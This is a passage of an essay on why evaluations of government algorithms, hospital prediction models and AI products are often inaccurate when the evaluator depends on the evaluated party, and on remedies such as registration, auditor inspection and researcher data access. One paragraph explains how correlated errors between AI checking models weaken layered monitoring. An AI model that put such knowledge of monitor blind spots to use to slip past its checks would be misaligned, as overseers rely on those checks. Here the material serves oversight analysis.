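In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated no legislation was necessary. Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed, because the number of cases was the same and the expected savings were almost the same.

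DHS ran pilots in 2015, in which only about 40% of people made contact. It could have predicted from this that the software would calculate most debts by averaging, but it never properly evaluated the pilots. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of those who had gone through the online system. DHS had used behavioural research in leaving its compliance team's phone number off the letters, so that people would reply online. It had not consulted welfare groups about how the letters might affect recipients.

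By then newspapers were reporting false debts, families in distress and a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry. DSS held back the 2014 advice and sent the Ombudsman a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, which cited no statute or court case. When the Ombudsman asked again, DSS handed over the 2014 advice and falsely said that DHS had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns.

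In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme calculated debts accurately from the available information and that its rules reflected the law. The first finding did little to show that people owed the debts. The woman in the example would owe $2,600 if she had earned $500 every fortnight, but she had not. Ministers nevertheless cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

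DHS also paid the consultancy PwC about $854,000, before tax, to review the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the agreed work did not include checking whether averaging produced accurate debts. Even so, the Royal Commission found that PwC's draft report revealed many inaccurate debts and savings that would fall short. PwC wrote a report of about 100 pages but never delivered it, apparently because of fear that it would become public. DHS still paid in full. Jason McNamara, the DHS official who managed the work, testified that PwC had already presented the same criticisms to the minister.

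Some people challenged their debts at a tribunal, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. DHS recalculated those debts and kept averaging for everyone else. Its own rules required it to refer the rulings for appeal, but it did not. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily learn about them. In 2018 a law firm advised DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but DSS never had the draft finalised.

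The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser rejected the practice and a case reached the Federal Court. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

### Who was responsible?

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS staff preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission called this serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either for prosecution, because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal court. It cleared the other four, including Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, and Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the plan's development.

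The two inquiries disagree about why DHS did not get outside legal advice in early 2017. Holmes concluded that Campbell had stopped it. The Anti-Corruption Commission found too little evidence for that and thought the most likely cause was Campbell's deputy, Malisa Golightly, who had written that she was not sure she wanted to "scare the horses". The second account is a better warning for other agencies because a department can remain uninformed even if no one at the top orders it.

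### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters when they claimed childcare benefits. In 2017 one of its own officials, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that the office had unlawfully stopped the benefits of 300 of these parents and should compensate them. DutchNews (2024) reports that officials discussed the memo but did nothing, and that it became public only in 2020, after MPs asked questions.

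IT auditors looking for missing records about the case searched about three million files by file and folder name, not by content, and didn't find the memo. Two top officials told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that they had not known of the memo. But two Dutch news organisations found that it had come up in crisis talks at the finance ministry, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021).

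The tax office had also kept a secret list of 270,000 people it suspected of fraud, for reasons that included having a second nationality and donating to mosques. PwC investigated, and in May 2022 the government acknowledged that institutional racism had played a part (DutchNews, 2022). PwC's work led to a public admission in the Netherlands, but its report in Australia was not delivered. This suggests that the client's willingness to hear and publish the findings mattered more than the choice of firm.

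Leiden University's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again* (2026) reports that the tax office is still withholding documents that explain why it accused particular parents of deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence.

The finance ministry may since have made the opposite mistake. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that the ministry had paid at least €30,000 each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, a total of at least €600 million. Officials had warned the ministry about this too. After the scandal, turning away a genuine victim was probably a greater political risk than paying too many people, so the ministry again had a reason to ignore the warnings.

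### Why Amsterdam stopped its welfare model

Amsterdam's city government tested a similar system, Smart Check, found that it was biased and abandoned it. Smart Check was a machine-learning model trained on past cases. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant to flag welfare applications, which an employee then investigated. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported on the test in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* for MIT Technology Review, in a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

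One way to test such a model is to compare how often it wrongly flags people in different groups. If it flags 60 of 200 women with correct applications and 40 of 200 men with correct applications, it exposes these women to needless investigation 1.5 times as often as the men. The city found bias when it first tested Smart Check, so it revised the model and tried it on real applications. Some bias remained in that pilot, including against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation.

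*Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post by a technology speaker, reports that the bias also changed direction, with the model wrongly singling out migrants and men at first, and Dutch nationals and women later. If so, the correction worked for the groups the city had been worried about but created a problem for others. If the city had tested the model only on old cases, it might have concluded that the correction had succeeded.

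Amsterdam evaluated Smart Check honestly after spending a great deal of time and money on it, so sunk costs alone do not prevent an honest evaluation. The city's aims probably helped. In its public description of the algorithm, it promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, so a biased result counted as a failure of the project. The Australian government, by contrast, had written Robodebt's savings into its budget before the first pilot, so a bad result would have left it short of money.

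Amsterdam could also return to its earlier way of choosing cases, whereas Robodebt's savings depended on replacing staff. When the journalists made a public records request, the city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, so outsiders could check the city's account of its failure. One city's decision cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. Stopping Smart Check also does not prove that Amsterdam's caseworkers treat applicants more fairly than the model did. Somebody would have to test their decisions in the same way.

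### What the UK's welfare department released

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested a fraud model for bias but did not release the results at first. The model examines requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and flags those with a higher risk of fraud for a caseworker to review. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, or about £570 each. A new claimant may need that money urgently, so even a short delay can cause hardship.

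DWP also had to deliver savings. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department was spending about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics, in the hope of saving many times that amount. A minister declined to publish the results of the model's trials because fraudsters might use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. That risk is a good reason to withhold the details that trigger a review, but a weaker reason to withhold how often the model flags people of different ages.

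The Public Law Project, a legal charity, eventually obtained an 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

Those two statements are compatible, because with enough cases even tiny differences are statistically significant. If the model flagged 5.0% of one group of 500,000 people and 5.1% of another, the gap would pass the usual significance test, as would a gap between 5% and 15%. Readers therefore need to know the size of each gap and how many of the extra people flagged had done nothing wrong.

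Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and DWP promised to publish its analyses of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*). In July 2025, DWP released an assessment covering the year to March. In it, DWP weighed the statistics on different groups against the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the delays to claimants, to judge whether the model was still a reasonable way to prevent fraud.

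Those are sensible considerations, since preventing a lot of fraud may justify a small disparity. But DWP benefits from the savings and also decides how much disparity is acceptable. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told MPs that the department would set standards "independent of the teams running this", according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. That would stop the model's developers from assessing their own work, but the people setting the standards would still answer to DWP.

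### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals face a different pressure because many buy predictive software from the company that already supplies their patient record system. Epic, a large American supplier of these systems, offers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic stated in its information sheet that the model's accuracy was 76% or more.

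That figure is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 50%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a figure of 63%, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. That is 13 percentage points better than chance, half the advantage that Epic had advertised.

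One of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used a clinical definition and dated its onset differently. Timing is crucial for a warning system, because an alert that arrives after doctors have noticed the sepsis is of little use, however accurate it is. A hospital that looked only at Epic's percentage would not have known about these differences.

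A later study of several health systems found that the model's accuracy varied between hospitals, so the result from one hospital may not hold at others. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The hospitals with the greatest need for a good warning system were therefore likely to get less accurate warnings. By the time of that study, more than half of US hospitals were using the model. Epic has since revised it, so the 2021 figure does not measure the current version's accuracy.

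### How many hospitals run their own tests?

In 2023, 65% of US hospitals surveyed used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. About a quarter of all hospitals surveyed were therefore using predictive models whose accuracy they had not tested locally. Use grew to 71% in 2024, according to ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government analysis of American Hospital Association survey data. In November 2025, the association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* noted that most hospitals evaluate their AI tools but that the depth varies, which means that a hospital that reports evaluating its models may have checked them only superficially.

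Nearly four in five hospitals in the 2023 survey used models from the supplier of their patient record system, and 24% used only those. Richer hospitals did more testing. Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test them, probably because they already employed people who knew how (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*), so those that relied most on a vendor's figures were often the least able to check them.

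Lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle to testing a model's accuracy than lack of patients. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year, 7% of them with sepsis, would have about 140 cases. That is enough to measure accuracy to within about five percentage points, which would distinguish a model that is 63% accurate from one that is 76% accurate. Testing for bias takes more patients. If one ethnic group made up a tenth of the patients, the hospital would have only 14 cases from that group, and the margin would be about 16 points. A small hospital could therefore discover within a year that a vendor's accuracy figure did not hold for its patients, but it would have to pool its records with other hospitals' to find out whether the model was less accurate for some groups.

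## What makes evaluations more accurate?

Evaluations become more accurate when evaluators announce their plans in advance and someone else checks their work. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from medicine, psychology, finance and pollution control. The table ranks the main remedies by the strength of the evidence that they improve accuracy, so an untested remedy near the bottom could still work well.

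| Remedy | How it should help | Best evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, central pay and re-checks | Auditors gain nothing by pleasing the auditee | The randomised experiment in Gujarat | A fund, and a result that others can re-measure |
| Inspection of auditors | Auditors who skip work risk a penalty | Comparisons of financial auditors with and without inspection | A permanent inspectorate |
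| Public registration of studies | Readers can spot changed plans and missing results | Before-and-after comparison of heart trials | Companies may run fewer studies |
| Data access and legal protection for outsiders | The company no longer decides who looks | Individual discoveries | Risks to privacy and security |
| Cooling-off periods and new payment models | Auditors depend less on the auditee's goodwill | Experience in other industries | Fewer experienced auditors, or a new levy |
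| Graded independence | Readers can see an audit's weakest point | A mathematical model | Technical work by auditor and auditee |
| Disclosure of financial ties alone | Readers can discount a biased source | An experiment in which it backfired | Very little |

### Registering studies in advance

Researchers can mislead readers by changing a study's main outcome after seeing the data, or by not publishing the study. Registering a trial exposes both, because the researchers enter its question, sample and main outcome in a public database before it begins. Anyone can later check whether they published a paper and whether it matches that plan.

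*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before the US opened its trial register in 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which the researchers might once have presented as the main result.

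Registration may not explain the whole fall. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, so new drugs had less room to help, and researchers may already have found the most effective treatments. But some journals now agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results, and in psychology, positive results are less common among these studies too. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of such papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Part of that gap may arise because researchers choose this option for ideas that are less likely to be true.

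Registration could have exposed the harm in the earlier example, where the company hid an effect of 0.10 SD by publishing only about six of 20 chatbot studies. If the company had reported all 20, readers would have had an estimate close to 0.10 SD, with a margin of about 0.04 either way. Even with a register that didn't include results, they could have seen that about 14 studies were missing.

A register does little good if nobody enforces its rules. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of the trials covered by a US reporting law had posted their results within the one-year deadline. Another team compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans and found unexplained discrepancies in 58.

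Leading medical journals enforce registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials. A technology company can launch an AI feature without publishing anything, so a regulator would have to require registration. Large companies also run far too many A/B tests to register them all. A workable rule might cover studies that measure users' health or wellbeing, and any study that the company wants to cite in public. It would have to include pilots, so that companies could not test several designs and register only the most favourable one.

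Registration's main drawback is that it gives companies another reason not to look for harm, so it would work better if companies also had a duty to study serious risks.

### Inspecting the auditors

American accounting firms used to review one another's work. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit listed companies. It visits the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors select individual audits, read the auditors' working papers and question the staff. The audited company still pays its auditor, so the system shows what inspection can achieve without changing who pays.

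Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with auditors in countries whose governments refused. Auditors in the countries that admitted inspectors were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. No such difference existed before inspections began. Countries that refused may differ in other ways, and an extra warning is not always correct, but this is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple before-and-after comparison.

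Inspection has not made financial audits reliable. In 2023, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits examined, although the inspectors deliberately concentrate on risky ones. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, also cheated on inspections. It hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, which let it revise those files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The PCAOB costs about $400 million a year, which it raises mainly through fees on listed companies.

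Two proposals would apply a similar approach to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommends an oversight board that would accredit auditors and help them get access to the systems they examine. The paper focuses mainly on auditors whom the auditee has not hired. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

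Either body would need auditors to keep records that an inspector could follow, including the data they received, the tests they ran and the results they left out. Inspectors could then check whether an auditor had done the work it described, although they could not say whether it had used the correct measure of wellbeing, because no agreed measure exists. In New York, state reviewers found at least 17 potential violations at companies where the city had found one, which suggests that such inspections would be worthwhile.

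### Ties, cooling-off periods and pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for outside auditors to check the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable models. It includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that audits should cover. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which would probably gain business if audits became normal.

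Their plan has three safeguards for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would also have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. The KPMG case shows why a waiting period might help, but a long one could leave auditors short of staff who understand the technology.

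Disclosing conflicts of interest costs the least of any safeguard, but it is also the least reliable on its own. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of the coins in a jar, and some earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The effect may not carry over to auditors, who have more to lose than volunteers in a laboratory, but disclosure would still leave their conflict in place.

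In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of having the auditee pay and the alternatives, which they want explored urgently. A regulator could collect a levy and assign auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. An insurer could also pay, since it wants to know how likely a claim is. That would work better for harms that lead to lawsuits than for those that rarely do, such as a slight increase in loneliness.

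The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much an auditor had to trust the company. The first matches the best current practice. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but according to the paper, neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The paper also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. Conclusions about a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks could therefore lapse very quickly.

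### Grading an auditor's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3, whereas most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. The auditor gets a grade in each of three respects: who controls it, what technology it shares with the auditee, and whether the auditee could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three is the overall grade. For example, an outside firm paid by the company it audits would get 2 for control. If it relied on logs that the company could edit, it would get 1 for evidence, so its overall grade could be no higher than 1.

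Their protocol is for AI agents, but shared technology matters wherever one AI system checks another. Suppose a developer's checking model misses 20% of harmful replies, and so does the auditor's. If their misses are unrelated, both models miss only 4% of harmful replies. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. With a correlation of 1, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. Adding more checkers of the same kind would not help much either, because at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them are worth at most two independent checkers. This already matters in practice, since OpenAI uses language models to look for signs of distress in conversations.

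The paper's mathematics is sound, but nobody has shown that audits with higher grades are more accurate. Its estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect comes from a model with assumed inputs rather than a count of real faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, a company could hand over tamper-proof records of how long people used a chatbot without anybody asking those people how they felt.

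### Letting outsiders in

Outside researchers can check a company's claims only if they can get data without risking a lawsuit. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting the political advertisements shown to volunteers, saying their tool broke its privacy rules. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had criticised it for allowing hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a small group may not be able to afford even a successful defence.

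In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts, though each promise would protect researchers only from the developer that makes it. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports similar protection for auditors who follow established good practice. That condition is sensible, because otherwise a person trying to misuse a chatbot could claim to be testing it.

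The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving researchers a right to data. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern the systemic risks the Act covers, including harm to wellbeing. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data, though the platform can ask it to amend the request to protect trade secrets or security.

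Under the rules, researchers can request data that includes the results of A/B tests, so they could ask what a company learned from trying out a feature instead of waiting for a leak. However, they have to know roughly what to ask for, and usage data is evidence about wellbeing only when combined with a survey or something similar. Researchers can request a chatbot's data only if the European Commission classes the service as a very large platform or search engine.

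Access to data has led to important discoveries, but no study has compared the accuracy of research with and without a right of access. Companies may also comply slowly. In October 2025 the European Commission said provisionally that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data. Meta disagreed.

### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states combines several of these remedies. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to many changes for users under 18. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), they include a two-hour daily limit that teenagers can remove only with a parent's permission, a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. and hidden "like" counts. An outside auditor will check that Meta does what it promised.

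Under the settlement described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on the choice of auditor. The auditor can question staff, examine systems, see raw data and internal documents, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise "non-binding".

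These terms are much stronger than those of the hiring-tool audits, but Meta can still veto a candidate. *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* (Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack) therefore overstates the change when it says that somebody other than Meta will, for the first time, choose who examines the design of its products. A firm that hopes for similar work at other technology companies might also want to avoid a reputation for harshness.

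Facebook's privacy audits offer a precedent. According to Lexology's *Facebook's new FTC independent assessor revealed*, an earlier assessor failed to spot the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of users. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed a stricter order, which requires the FTC to approve the assessor and bars the assessor from relying mainly on what managers say. After its first six months, the new assessor, Protiviti, reported significant faults as well as substantial investment, according to *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021).

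The stricter terms may have helped, although any assessor would have looked more closely after such a scandal. Protti (2021) wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that Protiviti's report had gone to the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of Facebook's board. The public learned about the faults because a news service obtained a copy.

### Wellbeing or compliance?

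The settlement's auditor will mainly measure compliance. Bansal and Hendrix say it will have whatever access it needs to evaluate how Meta implements the required changes. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says the auditor and the states will also assess the "efficacy" of the new features. But a feature could count as effective if teenagers spend less time on Instagram, see fewer harmful posts or feel better, and only the last of these is a measure of wellbeing.

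A time limit could succeed by the first standard and fail by the last. Suppose the limit cuts a teenager's daily use of Instagram from 160 minutes to 120, and she spends the other 40 on TikTok. The auditor could correctly report that the limit works, although her mood might not change. Such switching is realistic. Adults who left Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment moved all of the time they saved to other apps, and Meta says that teenagers who meet restrictions on one app "simply move to another".

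The settlement's definitions also limit what the auditor is likely to find. Meta has promised to evaluate regularly how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, but Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack point out that the agreement defines harmful experiences as behaviour that violates Meta's own Community Standards. Unlike Meta's earlier survey of bad experiences, a count based on this definition would miss distress from posts that break no rule, and Meta could lower the count by relaxing its rules.

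Scientific American (2026) reports that a new foundation will study teenagers' wellbeing online, and Meta has said it will share data from users who consent. But Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack could not find the foundation among the settlement's obligations. If Meta's support is voluntary, the company could presumably limit or end it.

A company of Meta's size could measure the effect on wellbeing without much difficulty. It could introduce a new limit for a random half of teenagers a month before the rest, and ask both groups how they felt. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD, it would need about 6,400 teenagers in each group (16 ÷ 0.05²). The states would have to accept a month's delay for the second group, but they would learn whether the limit helps, which they cannot learn from an audit of compliance.

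### Supporters, critics and what happens next

Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns to protect children from technology companies, told Bansal and Hendrix that the auditor would ensure the new protections "are actually effective". California's attorney general stressed the auditor's "expansive access to information and resources", according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The settlement also prohibits Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta praised a feature that the auditor had found useless, the states would already have evidence that the praise was misleading.

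Former Meta employees who criticised the company also see the auditor as a key part of the deal (Swift, 2026, *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*). New Mexico, which won its case in court, did not get an equivalent.

The most serious criticism is about secrecy. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed independent checks but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The public will get a yearly summary, from which Meta can exclude anything it considers "nonpublic, proprietary, or Confidential". The states will therefore know more than they did before the trial, but parents and researchers will still depend largely on what Meta chooses to release.

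Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, called the Meta settlement a "Trojan horse" for self-regulation, with "no real disclosure of harm". He added in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) that he could see no monitoring of internal data, though he had read the agreement for only an hour. The auditor's right to raw data addresses his concern about monitoring but not the one about disclosure.

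The settlement also limited what the public learned, because it ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg testified. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that the group would have preferred the trial to continue so that people could hear more about what Meta knew. Greene (2026) objects to the required age checks, arguing in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that they threaten the rights of every user, including adults.

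The judge approved the settlement on the day the parties filed it, after raising concerns about how Meta was handling attorney–client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Privilege could matter again if Meta tried to withhold research from the auditor by claiming it was legal advice. Because the auditor reports once a year, its first findings are unlikely before 2027. Most of the settlement's terms last ten years, but the auditor requirement can end after five.

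About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on TikTok and YouTube contributing similar sums and adopting time limits, night-time blocks and better age checks. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) does not list an auditor among these conditions. If both companies accept, Meta must tighten its own daily limit, which would give the states another opportunity to ask for a randomised test.
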